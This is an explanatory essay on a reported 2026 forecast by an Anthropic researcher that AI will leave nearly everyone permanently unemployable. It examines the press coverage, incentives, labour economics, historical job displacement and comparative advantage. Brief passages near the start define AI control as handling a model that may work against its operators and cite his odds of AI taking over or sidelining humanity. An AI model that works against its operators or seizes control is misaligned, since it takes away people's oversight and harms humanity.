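# Tao Lin's November 2026 forecast that almost everyone will become permanently unemployable

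## What Tao Lin said and how it was reported

In November 2026 Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, forecast that artificial intelligence will leave almost everyone permanently unemployable. He expects people to lose their present jobs, move briefly into other ones, lose those too, and then live on money from the state. Lin made the forecast in a video interview with Palisade Research, a nonprofit. Within days newspapers and websites from India to Serbia had reported it, often adding a date he had not given.

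The fear that machines will take people's work is much older than AI. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930, but he thought the problem would last only until people found new uses for their labour. Lin forecasts that almost everyone will become permanently unemployable.

### Lin, Palisade Research and the interview

Lin had worked at Anthropic for about a year and a half by then, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*, an Indian newspaper's fairly full account of the interview. His earlier work there was on automated alignment research, which means using AI systems to study how to make AI systems behave as intended, and on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be working against its operators. He now works on safeguards. That job involves monitoring the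 requests people send to Claude and blocking harmful ones, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking. None of these jobs has much to do with labour markets, which matters later. (He is a different person from the American novelist Tao Lin.)

Palisade Research is an American nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI (Gupta, *'All humans will become unemployable'*, IBTimes India, 2026). It also makes videos about AI for the general public. Eli Tyre conducted the interview, which runs for about an hour. Palisade published it on 15 November 2026, according to *Istraživač Anthropica* (2026), on the Serbian technology site Štreberi.

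### Five claims, with different degrees of certainty

Lin's forecast contains at least five claims, and Lin was more confident in some than in others. The press mostly treated them as a single claim.

1. **Broadly superhuman AI is about 1.3 years away.** Lin defined it as AI as good as or better than the best human expert at almost every field, with programming, filmmaking and politics among his examples. Free Press Journal reported this as his personal forecast, with no probability or range around it.
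2. **Everyone loses their current job and moves "briefly" to a different occupation.** Lin called this, together with what follows it, "the most predictable effect" of AI.
3. **Pretty much all humans then become permanently unemployable and rely on government welfare.** He thought this "very likely". He put no date on it beyond "sometime after that".
4. **Physical labour takes longer.** Lin said the change would not happen overnight, because companies would first have to build better robots and then manufacture billions of them.
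5. **Mass unemployment in 2027 is extremely unlikely.** The Chinese technology site IT Home reported this in *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026).

GOLIKEHELLMACHINE's *Who is Work For?* (2026), a hostile blog post, has the longest direct quotation of the jobs forecast and links it to a point about fifteen minutes into the video. In the post, as in the press accounts, the forecast follows a question about whether AI will take over the world. Lin put the chance of that below 50 percent, and the chance that AI eventually sidelines humanity at around 20 percent, then turned to job losses as the more predictable outcome. The phrase "most predictable" therefore shows that Lin finds the end of employment more likely than a takeover, but not how much more likely.

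"Very likely" is a stronger claim. For nearly everyone to become unemployable, AI has to reach the level Lin describes, robots have to arrive in huge numbers, employers have to hand the work over, and there must be almost no paid work left that people can still win, whether on price or because a customer wants a human. The outcome can't be more probable than the least probable of these conditions. If "very likely" means an 80 percent chance, to pick a figure for illustration, and the four conditions were independent, each would need a probability of about 95 percent, since 0.95 to the fourth power is about 0.81. They are probably not independent, because AI that outdoes the best engineers would presumably speed up the design of robots, so the required probabilities are somewhat lower. The lack of a deadline also makes the forecast more likely to come true, because it leaves more time for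 the conditions to be met. But this is still a lot to be very confident about, and Lin could easily be right about AI's abilities and wrong about one of the other conditions.

The evidence for the remark about 2027 is weaker than for the rest. IT Home paraphrased it in Chinese, so "extremely" may be the reporter's word and not Lin's. Free Press Journal omits the remark but includes the caution about robots. IT Home linked the remark to the same reasoning, that even if AI can take on a great deal of mental work, replacing people in the physical economy needs advanced robots, automated factories and supporting facilities on a large scale. The two accounts are consistent enough that the paraphrase is probably accurate in substance. It doesn't specify what Lin counts as mass unemployment. He plausibly meant unemployment far above that of an ordinary recession, but the exact level is unknown.

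The quotations that did appear in English also differ in smaller ways. Joe Wilkins of the technology site Futurism, in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable" After Its IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), quotes Lin as saying "a new occupation" where the blog has "a different occupation". More seriously, his longer quotation of the "very likely" sentence omits the word "permanently", which is in the blog's version. The omission doesn't change the meaning, because both versions also have Lin saying that people will have "no hope of ever finding employment again".

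### Unemployed and unemployable

Lin said "unemployable", but some coverage changed this to "unemployed". The Israeli news site Walla used both words in *חוקר בחברת AI מזהיר*. It wrote in the headline that almost all humans would become unemployed, but in the description below, it quoted Lin as saying that people would become permanently unemployable.

A person is unemployed if they are out of work and looking for it. In a normal economy, somebody usually hires them eventually. A person is unemployable, as the term is used here, if they can't find any paid work that covers the cost of living, however long they look. Lin's forecast contains both conditions, one after the other. People who lose a job and move to another are unemployed only in between, if at all. They become unemployable only when they lose the later job and have no other to move to.

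The distinction also affects how people could tell if Lin turned out to be right. Official unemployment rates count only people without a job who have recently looked for one. If nearly everyone knew there was no work, few would look, and the unemployment rate could be low. The share of adults who have a job would be a much better guide, since it falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking.

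### Does 1.3 years mean 2027?

A period of 1.3 years from the day Palisade published the interview ends in early March 2028. But Free Press Journal gave Lin's figure as about 1.3 years, "or roughly the end of 2027", and much of the coverage used 2027. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because anything between 1.25 and 1.35 years after publication falls between mid-February and late March 2028.

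The two figures agree if Lin spoke around the middle of September, two months before the video came out. IT Home wrote as if he gave the interview on 15 November, but Štreberi treated that day only as the publication date, and an interview of this length could well take some weeks to edit. Alternatively, someone other than Lin may have converted the 1.3 years into a date. The forecast spread on X on 17 November, before most of the press reports, and Mark (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI could make nearly everyone unemployable*, reproduced two of the posts. In one, the poster wrote that Lin thinks superintelligence is about 1.3 years away, then added in a separate sentence that this is roughly the end of 2027, so the poster seems to have worked out the date.

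A few months make little difference to the forecast, and there is more uncertainty about what the number means. "1.3 years" could refer to the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, or to the single most likely date. These can be years apart if the forecaster also thinks there's a fair chance that progress stalls. It is unclear from the press accounts which he meant.

The headlines gave 2027 as the year in which people would lose their work. Gupta and the Indian news site Sakshi Post both converted 1.3 years into 15 months. Sakshi Post's headline was *AI Could Make Humans Unemployable by 2027?* (2026), although 15 months from the article's publication is February 2028.

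### Expert-level AI and mass unemployment are separate events

Even if Lin is right about the technology, and at the end of 2027 an AI system is as good as the best human expert in almost every field, very few people could be out of work that day. This is because his definition covers only what a system can do, and unemployment depends on what employers have done about it. A system that diagnoses a broken boiler better than any heating engineer still needs someone, or something, to carry the new pump up the stairs. In an office, a manager has to buy the system, trust it and reorganise the work around it. A worker who does lose a job this way may find another, as Lin himself expects at first.

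IT Home made a similar point by citing a finding from Anthropic alongside the forecast. It reported that 68 percent of the observed use of Claude involves tasks that AI could in theory do alone, and said this does not necessarily mean that anyone has lost their job.

Ben Werdmuller, a technology writer who dislikes the forecast, pointed out in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon* (2026) that AI doesn't have to be better than you to take your job. It needs only to be good enough and cheap enough that someone finds it profitable to replace you. He gave newsrooms owned by the American publisher McClatchy as a recent case. Expert-level AI is therefore neither enough for mass unemployment nor strictly necessary for a lot of job losses, so the date when AI reaches expert level can't be treated as the date when mass unemployment begins.

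By the available accounts, Lin distinguished the arrival of broadly superhuman AI from mass unemployment, which he ruled out for 2027 because there would be too few robots. That reason is not quite sufficient by itself. A shortage of robots explains why plumbers and warehouse staff will keep working, but not why accountants and programmers will, and losing a large part of office work in a single year would be mass unemployment. The claim about 2027 is still rather easy to accept, mostly because of timing. If broadly superhuman AI arrives at the very end of 2027 or in early 2028, it will have almost no time to put people out of work in 2027. But the claim offers little comfort, because it is compatible with mass unemployment in 2029.

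Several outlets merged the two events. The clearest error is by Wilkins, who wrote that Lin expects pretty much all humans to become permanently unemployable "in a span of mere months". Lin said that AI "will be more capable than you, personally, very soon", but used "sometime after that" when describing how employment ends. In the Futurism article, a single quotation has the "very soon" sentence directly after the one about everyone becoming unemployable, so a reader would naturally take "very soon" to cover both.

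Sakshi Post corrected its headline later in the article, which says the prediction does not establish that AI will replace the whole workforce in that time. The description under Walla's headline presents permanent unemployability as a forecast for 2027. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become 'Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) is milder. Its summary for search engines says people will live on welfare "as superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027", but the article opens by saying that this could happen "eventually".

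Some of the distortion made the forecast much weaker. Lin spoke of pretty much all humans on Earth, but Free Press Journal reduced this to "most people" in its opening lines, and Sakshi Post wrote of large sections of the workforce "struggling to find jobs". Reports also repeatedly changed his "very likely" to "could". A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought Lin expected this sooner than he did and, quite often, that he considered it less likely.

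### Did Lin have a reason to exaggerate?

Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public on 19 November, four days after the interview came out. Wilkins's article focused on this. Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity that converts into common stock, so people like Lin stood to gain from a successful offering. Investors will presumably pay more for shares in a company if they believe its AI will soon do everybody's job. Lin therefore had a financial interest in making the product sound frightening. Wilkins quoted the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who had called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" earlier in the year. GOLIKEHELLMACHINE made the same complaint more rudely, suggesting that Lin could dry his tears with hundred-dollar bills. Werdmuller thought that talk of AI ending civilisation is a great way to make AI seem more powerful than it is.

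Lin does have a financial interest in Anthropic, but nobody outside the company knows its size. As Wilkins noted, Anthropic's filings do not list what individual employees hold. That interest seems unlikely to explain the interview. The largest share offering in history was unlikely to depend on what one employee told a nonprofit's video channel. If the talk about the end of 2027 means that Lin recorded the interview in September, he also spoke two months before the sale.

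His statements would also be an odd advertisement for Anthropic. Lin gave the late-2027 date as his own view, not Anthropic's, according to Free Press Journal, and he asked AI companies to slow their research to about a quarter of its current pace. He argued that the pressure to ship models quickly leaves too little time for safety testing. Investors buy Anthropic's shares expecting fast growth, and a company that took his advice would probably grow more slowly.

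Speaking for himself doesn't rule out a bias from his own shares. Asking for a slowdown also risks little if you don't expect to get one, and a slowdown that bound every company equally might suit those already in front. But others were worried too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), published by Gizmodo on 24 November, summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. It described staff at both companies who suspected their leaders of caring too much about winning the race, including some who wanted all training of new models to stop. Lin's request to slow to a quarter of the present pace is moderate by comparison. The simplest explanation of the interview is that he believes what he said.

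Even if he doesn't, or his shares have coloured his judgement without his noticing, less follows about the forecast than Wilkins implied. A motive to say something regardless of its truth can cancel the weight of the testimony, but it can't make the testimony evidence that the thing is false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gave the forecast a one in ten chance before hearing of Lin, and a disinterested insider would be three times as likely to make such a forecast if it were true as if it were false. Hearing it from that insider should raise the reader's estimate to one in four. If Lin would have said the same thing either way because of his shares, the reader learns nothing from his saying it and should stay at one in ten.

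The same reasoning limits how much credit Lin should get for being an insider. Sakshi Post found the warning especially notable because it came from someone involved in developing advanced AI. That is reasonable for the 1.3 years, since a person at Anthropic may see models and research results before the public does. It matters much less for the claims about jobs, because monitoring requests to Claude gives Lin no special view of how fast factories can turn out robots or what customers will still pay a human to do. On those questions his word is worth little more than any other well-informed person's, whether or not he owns shares, and the forecast has to rest on arguments that anyone can check. Wilkins raised an objection of that kind, that after years of warnings from Anthropic and its peers there is so far scant evidence of lost jobs, and it is equally strong whether or not Lin owns stock.

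## How displaced workers move to new jobs, and when those jobs are automated too

Lin expects most people to find another job after AI takes their current one. Economists have a well-developed account of how displaced workers move between jobs, which helps identify what would have to change for the second job to be their last.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The usual version of this account comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They treat a job as a set of tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers, reconciles the accounts and explains the results to the owner of the business. Software that enters invoices changes the job but doesn't end it, because the bookkeeper still does the other tasks.

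When a machine does a task more cheaply than people can, they lose that work, which is called displacement. But cheaper production also lowers prices, so customers buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else. Both increase demand for the tasks that people still do. If bookkeeping becomes cheap enough, for example, some shops that never had a bookkeeper will hire one. People also come up with new tasks, such as wiring solar panels. If people are better or cheaper at these tasks than machines are, the new tasks bring labour back into production, which economists call reinstatement. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, described in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), reinstatement always raises both the demand for labour and the labour share, which is the part of national income that people earn by working.

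Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them, so people earn 60 percent of national income. If machines take over 12 of those 60 tasks, people's share falls to 48 percent, and national income has to grow by 25 percent for their total pay to return to its earlier level (0.48 × 1.25 = 0.60). If national income grows by only 10 percent, their total pay falls by 12 percent, through lower wages, fewer jobs or both. If people find enough new tasks to bring their share back to 60 percent, their total pay rises in line with national income.

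Demand for human work does not fall if growth and new tasks together make up for the tasks that machines take over. Growth alone can be enough when machines take over a few tasks, but if they left people with only 6 of the 100 tasks, income would have to rise tenfold.

There is some reason to expect new tasks to keep up with automation. When machines take over work, it becomes cheaper to produce things with labour, so firms have less reason to automate further and more reason to develop products that need people. In the 2018 article's model, this incentive can keep automation and new tasks in balance indefinitely, unless capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, in which case machines end up doing every task. But in a summary for non-specialists, Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote that new tasks need not arrive as fast as automation removes old ones, and that the incentive may be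 too weak. Based on their 2019 estimates for American industries, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

In these terms, Lin is forecasting the end of reinstatement. A new task helps workers only if people do it better or more cheaply than a machine. If AI matches the best human experts in almost every field, it can probably do most new tasks about as soon as somebody thinks of them, so a firm with an idea for a new product would have no particular reason to hire people to make it. The forecast therefore requires AI to take both the tasks people do now and the ones they would otherwise have moved to, and showing that AI can do today's jobs establishes only the first part.

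In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh gave a reason to think that AI could take both workers' old jobs and the new ones they move to. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can.) They break work down into very small operations, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and argue that new jobs only recombine these. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, was a new job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. AI that can do every such operation should also be able to do the next job that combines them.

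This is plausible, but Korinek and Suh assume it, and combining familiar pieces of work for an unfamiliar purpose may itself be a hard task. For example, trainees can often do each part of a job some time before they can do the whole job.

The outcome also depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh consider both possibilities. If there is no maximum, there is always some work that machines can't do, though it may be too little to keep wages up. If there is a maximum, which they think the brain's finite computing capacity implies, machines that keep improving eventually surpass it. In the abstract of a revised version, they put more weight on speed and say that there is always enough work for humans if automation is slow enough.

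### How long the next job lasts

Lin did not say how long "briefly" was in the passage that Wilkins quoted. The simple model below gives some idea of how long it could be, but its numbers are invented and only illustrate how the speed of automation affects someone who retrains.

Jobs can be placed on a scale according to how difficult they are for machines. The automation frontier is the line between tasks that machines can do at an acceptable cost and tasks that still need people, and it moves up the scale by v points a year. When it reaches a worker's job, the worker spends r years retraining for another job d points further up. The frontier reaches that job d/v years after it reached the old one. Retraining takes up r of those years, so the new job lasts d/v − r years.

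The table below shows the results for a new job 10 points away (d = 10) and a year of training (r = 1). The last column assumes the worker repeats the same move each time the frontier catches up.

| Speed of the frontier (v) | Frontier reaches the new job after | New job lasts | Share of time in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 10 years | 9 years | 90% |
| 2 points a year | 5 years | 4 years | 80% |
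| 5 points a year | 2 years | 1 year | 50% |
| 10 points a year | 1 year | no time at all | 0% |

At a speed of 1, the worker has a roughly ordinary career with occasional retraining. At 5, the new job lasts a year, which fits "briefly" well enough. At 10, automation reaches the new job on the day the worker finishes training for it.

If the frontier kept moving at a constant speed of 5, though, the worker would alternate between a year of training and a year of work for as long as there were harder jobs to move to. That would be miserable, but it isn't the permanent unemployability Lin forecasts. For the worker to get one brief job and then no more, either the frontier has to speed up, say from 5 during the first move to 10 by the second, or the worker has to reach the top of the scale. Lin presumably expects both, since AI that does most AI research could improve faster, and AI better than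 the best experts is close to the top of the scale by definition.

Retraining can also lose a worker money even if the new job still exists when the training ends. Suppose a year of training costs the worker a year's pay in fees and lost earnings, and each year in the new job earns them half a year's pay more than they could make untrained. They then need two years in the job to break even. Including the year of training, the frontier must take at least three years to reach the job, so it can't move faster than about 3.3 points a year. At speeds between 3.3 and 10 points a year, the worker could get the new job but would lose money by training for it. An employer deciding whether to pay for an apprenticeship, or a bank deciding whether to lend for a degree, would have to do a similar calculation.

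Aiming higher does not necessarily help. A job 20 points away takes longer to be automated, but it probably also takes longer to learn. If people learn at a steady 10 points a year, that job takes two years to learn, and no choice of job works once the frontier also moves at 10 points a year. For retraining to work, people have to learn faster than the frontier moves.

Restrepo has since studied the path more formally in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where workers move from task to task until AI can do the last one their skills allow. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) The path depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least computation, workers move gradually into the others, and their wages dip for a while without any sudden drop. If computing power is plentiful and the algorithms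 are the bottleneck, firms automate each task as soon as somebody gets it to work. Employment in that task then falls at once, and pay can fall with it. People who can still do something AI can't may earn a large premium for a time, but they lose it abruptly when AI becomes able to do their last task. Restrepo does not think wages then fall to zero, but the loss could still be severe.

The single scale is the least realistic part of the illustration. Lin expects AI to take mental work well before robots take physical work, so there are at least two frontiers moving at different speeds. An accountant who becomes a plumber moves to work where the frontier may advance by 1 point a year instead of 10, and could have nine years in the new job instead of none. For people who make that kind of move, "briefly" could last quite a long time. But many other displaced workers would try to make the same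 move, and they would compete for the same jobs.

### When everyone becomes a plumber

The United States has 17.8 million workers in administrative support and 13.1 million in sales, according to Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a skilled trade employs a million people and that its pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so 1 percent more workers means roughly half a percent less pay. If one in ten administrative support workers joined the trade, it would have 2.78 million people and pay would fall by 40 percent.

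Displaced workers would spread over many trades, and licences and apprenticeships would slow their entry. These barriers protect the pay of people already in a trade by keeping displaced workers out. Restrepo's premium for work that AI can't yet do also depends on them. Whether electricians get rich as AI takes over office work, for example, depends on how easily other people can become electricians.

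Demand for the trades would also change, and could rise or fall. In *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, a blog post replying to Lin, Polemic Paine (2026) pointed out that some of the money firms spend on AI pays the builders and electricians who put up data centres and power stations, but conceded that this spending employs far fewer people per pound than the jobs it replaces. Demand from households could fall, because people who lose their jobs, such as accountants, are unlikely to pay for work like a new kitchen.

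Crowding can lower wages sharply while plenty of human work is left. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI rapidly automates mental work, but a long tail of harder tasks still needs people. Wages still collapse because there are more workers than those tasks can absorb. Some workers have to compete directly with machines, and because all workers in the model are interchangeable, that competition sets everyone's pay. Wages recover once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again. A crowded labour market could therefore make many people unemployable before any robot can do their new job, because the pay would be too low to live on, though in this simulation that would be temporary.

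Low pay also slows automation, because employers will replace a human plumber with a robot only if the robot is cheaper. Restrepo argues that the work AI leaves to people in the long run isn't worth spending computing power on, because so many workers are available for it at such low wages. When displaced workers crowd into a job, it therefore pays less and lasts longer, and a forecast based only on what machines can do will miss both effects.

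### What happened to earlier displaced workers

The largest move out of any occupation is probably the move out of farming. About nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and fewer than 2 percent do now, according to Polemic Paine. This shift, often the first example people give of workers finding other work, took more than two centuries, at an average of less than half a percentage point a year. Much of it came from farmers' children choosing other work, so many farmers never had to retrain. In the illustration above, this corresponds to a frontier that moves so slowly that most jobs outlast the people doing them.

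The best evidence on where the new work came from is *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which covers the United States from 1940 to 2018. Census clerks keep an index of the job titles people write on their forms, with about 30,000 entries for occupations, and add new titles as they find them. *New Frontiers* compared successive editions of the index to see when each title first appeared. "Technician, fingernail" was added in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The paper estimated that most people now work in specialties that are new since 1940, and the 2022 working paper put the share at 60 percent as of 2018.

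People sometimes overstate this result. For instance, the investment firm Apollo titled a 2024 chart *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist in 1940*. But as Autor and colleagues explained, new work often means new expertise within an old activity, or a niche that has grown large enough to have its own name. People painted fingernails for money well before 2000, for example. The 60 percent figure is good evidence that paid work keeps dividing into new specialties, but it doesn't mean that three in five people do something nobody did in 1940.

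The study's less famous findings matter more for Lin's forecast. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents granted since 1920 with descriptions of what workers in each occupation do and what the occupation produces. A patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation because it resembles what mail handlers do, while a method of strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it adds to what nail technicians can offer. New job titles appeared where there was augmentation, but automation did not produce them. To check that inventions caused these changes rather than the reverse, the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents. They found that augmentation increased employment in an occupation and automation reduced it.

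New kinds of work therefore don't tend to appear in an occupation that machines are taking over, and its workers have to go elsewhere. That has become harder since 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, a lot of new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but afterwards most of it was in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A displaced clerk thus has to make a large step up into a profession or take a pay cut. Current AI can also do many of the tasks in the professions, so the clerk's new job may be automated quite soon too. Autor and colleagues found signs that automation has reduced the demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades, while the benefits of augmentation have not grown to match, but they warned that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion.

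Telephone operators are a closer parallel to what Lin describes, since their job was fairly new when it was automated. The first exchanges opened in the late 1870s, and by the early twentieth century operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed automatic switching in more than half of the country's telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates the effects by comparing cities that switched at different times. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. However, ten years after the switch, women who had been operators when it happened were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

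So the next generation adjusted much better than the people who lost their jobs, and later research on layoffs fits this. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow workers who left sharply shrinking firms after at least six years there. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, they were still losing about 25 percent of their former earnings several years later. The losses were large even for those who found work at similar firms.

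Manning and Aguirre review the research since then, much of it equally discouraging. In some studies the losses last 15 to 20 years. American workers aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find another job after losing one than those aged 35 to 44. Workers who moved into more demanding jobs were earning what they would have earned without the job loss within seven years, while those who moved into less demanding ones never recovered. If Lin's "briefly" means a year or two, almost nobody would have time for their earnings to recover before losing the second job. These studies mostly describe people who lost their jobs while the rest of the economy was still hiring.

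New work doesn't guarantee higher pay either. From the 1790s to the 1840s, British output per worker rose while ordinary wages barely moved. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. Robert Allen, who named it, estimated that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12 percent. Polemic Paine explains that mill owners put their profits into more mills and machines before buying the things that employ people. Wages did eventually follow, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulation once investment has caught up. But a fifty-year pause is longer than most working lives, and someone who started in a mill at fifteen in 1795 would have benefited very little from the later rise.

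### Could today's office workers make the move?

Manning and Aguirre estimated which American workers would cope best if AI took their jobs. They covered 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of the workforce. For each occupation, they used an existing measure of exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI can do or help with. This measure does not predict job loss. They then built an index of adaptive capacity that gives equal weight to workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and how many of them are 55 or older.

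More exposed workers tend to be better placed to adapt, with a correlation of 0.50 between exposure and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, most of them clerical. The 2.5 million general office clerks score 22 out of 100 for adaptive capacity, while web designers, whose jobs are even more exposed, score 100.

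But the encouraging result comes more from workers' savings than from their ability to change occupation. Exposure correlates at 0.59 with savings and only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings can pay for a longer job search or a year of training. In the illustration, they help the worker get through r, but they don't slow the frontier or create a job beyond it.

The measure of transferable skills has a deeper problem if Lin is right. It scores an occupation highly when its skills resemble those of many other occupations, with extra weight on occupations that the government expects to grow by 2034. This is a sensible way to measure someone's options in an ordinary economy, but AI that can do a financial analyst's work can probably do most work that calls for similar skills. The jobs that are easiest for the analyst to move to may therefore be automated next. A worker facing this kind of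 automation needs a job that is similar enough to their old one for them to move into but different enough that AI can't do it, and there may not be many of those.

Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations, workers who look adaptable today might have different options, and that an influx of clerical workers into child care could worsen the prospects of people already working there. Their index is therefore a reasonable guide to who would cope with a wave of layoffs in an otherwise normal economy. It is much less useful for the later part of Lin's forecast, in which the jobs that displaced workers would move to disappear too.

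### Earlier machines couldn't learn the new jobs

The usual reply to Lin is that people have always found new work. Polemic Paine argues this using the example of the labourers who dug the railway cuttings of the 1830s. A labourer asked how the railways would affect employment could have predicted the ruin of the coaching inns, but would not have predicted Thomas Cook's first excursion in 1841, the package holiday, the commuter suburb or fish and chips in inland towns. Being unable to name future jobs is therefore weak evidence that there won't be any.

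The historical record strongly supports the prediction that people will want new things once the old ones are cheap. That matters for anyone who finds Lin's forecast convincing because they can't think what else people would do. But in every earlier case, firms needed people to provide the new things because machines couldn't. The railway created work for people partly because a locomotive could only pull trains, and couldn't run a boarding house in Blackpool or fry the fish. The record contains no test of the situation Lin describes, in which a machine can do nearly everything, so even two hundred years of it tell us little about what would happen then.

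This doesn't show that Lin is right, and his side can exaggerate the contrast, since machines also took over new jobs in the past. Automating the telephone operators' work took about half a century, because engineers had to invent a separate machine for it and AT&T then had to install it city by city. If AI is as general as Lin expects, it might need only written instructions and access to the right files to take over a new kind of office work. The two sides therefore disagree about how long people will keep a new kind of work before AI can do it as well and as cheaply. The old pattern continues if that takes forty years, but if it takes six months, hardly anyone will have a reason to train for the new job.

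Researchers could test Lin's forecast by taking the job titles that first appear in vacancies from 2026 onwards and recording how many people employers hire into them, at what pay, and for how long. The census index is too slow, because clerks revise it only once a decade. Layoffs among office workers wouldn't settle the question, since both sides expect people to lose their present jobs. Better evidence for Lin would be new businesses that grow quickly and hire hardly anyone, or new occupations that shrink within a few years as AI takes them over. If many laid-off office workers instead move into jobs that few people had heard of in 2026, and still hold them five years later, AI isn't taking over new jobs fast enough for Lin to be right.

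## Whether people could still earn a living once AI does every job better

Even if AI takes over new jobs as fast as people invent them, until it does every job better than any human, many economists think employers would still pay people to work. Their reason is that an employer can gain by hiring someone who is worse at everything than the alternative. If they are right, people could always find some paid work, and whether Lin is right to call them "permanently" unemployable depends on how much that work would pay.

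### Comparative advantage in an example

A producer has a comparative advantage in a product if they give up less of other things to make it than another producer would. The economist David Ricardo used this idea two centuries ago to show that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour one unit of computing can write 100 reports or give 20 lessons, while a person can write one report or give one lesson. The AI is far better at both, but each lesson it gives uses computing that could have written 5 reports, while a lesson from the person takes time in which they could have written only one. If the person gives the AI's owner a lesson in exchange for 3 reports, the owner ends up with 2 more reports than if the AI had given the lesson, and the person ends up with 2 more than if they had spent the hour writing. Both gain whenever a lesson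 trades for between 1 and 5 reports. This works only while computing is scarce. If the owner had more computing than they could use, the AI could give the lesson without writing any fewer reports, and the owner would have no reason to trade for one.

The same example shows the most the person can earn. If a unit of computing rents for 2 dollars an hour, an AI lesson costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for a lesson of the same quality. The person gives one lesson an hour, so they earn at most 10 cents an hour, or 2 cents if they write reports instead. For them to earn 10 dollars an hour from lessons, the rent would have to reach 200 dollars an hour.

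Comparative advantage therefore guarantees some wage, but not one a person can live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 reply to a more optimistic writer, also argues that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and still earn a fraction of what they earn now.

### Will computing stay scarce enough?

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at all of them. AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given time, and people don't. The owners of that computing power will use it where it earns most and leave the rest of the work to people. In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce 1,000 dollars of value in an hour as a doctor or 2,000 dollars as an electrical engineer,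 while a human doctor produces 200 dollars. Using the AI as a doctor means giving up 2,000 dollars to get 1,000, so it makes sense for the human to see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing so.

The doctor keeps her job here because Smith set the value of the computing at 2,000 dollars an hour. If it were 500 dollars, the patient could get an appointment worth 1,000 dollars for 500, and the doctor couldn't compete even if she worked for nothing. The same is true at any value below 800 dollars. This is worse for her than the 10 cents in the lesson example, and it happens because the patient wants one good appointment rather than five poor ones. When extra quantity can't make up for lower quality, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any wage in that job. The doctor would need to find work where doing less per hour is still worth something, such as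 picking fruit.

Technologists often told Smith that he underestimated how cheap computing would become. He replied that no amount of computing would matter, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society demands more of what AI produces, and the value of computing in its best use therefore keeps rising. The economics website Econlib has published a similar defence, in which demand for computing grows faster than its cost falls, keeping it scarce relative to human labour.

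The price of the computing that can replace an hour of someone's work limits what they can earn for that hour. Demand for computing will probably grow enormously, but its price can fall even as total spending on it soars. If spending rises tenfold and the quantity of computing rises a hundredfold, each unit costs a tenth of what it did. Better software can lower the limit on wages further by getting more work out of each unit.

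Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that Smith's argument holds, but only in the short term. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that comparative advantage will keep people relevant at first, but that in the long run AI will be so broadly effective and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer apply. Strictly speaking, it would still apply, but people's wages would be tiny.

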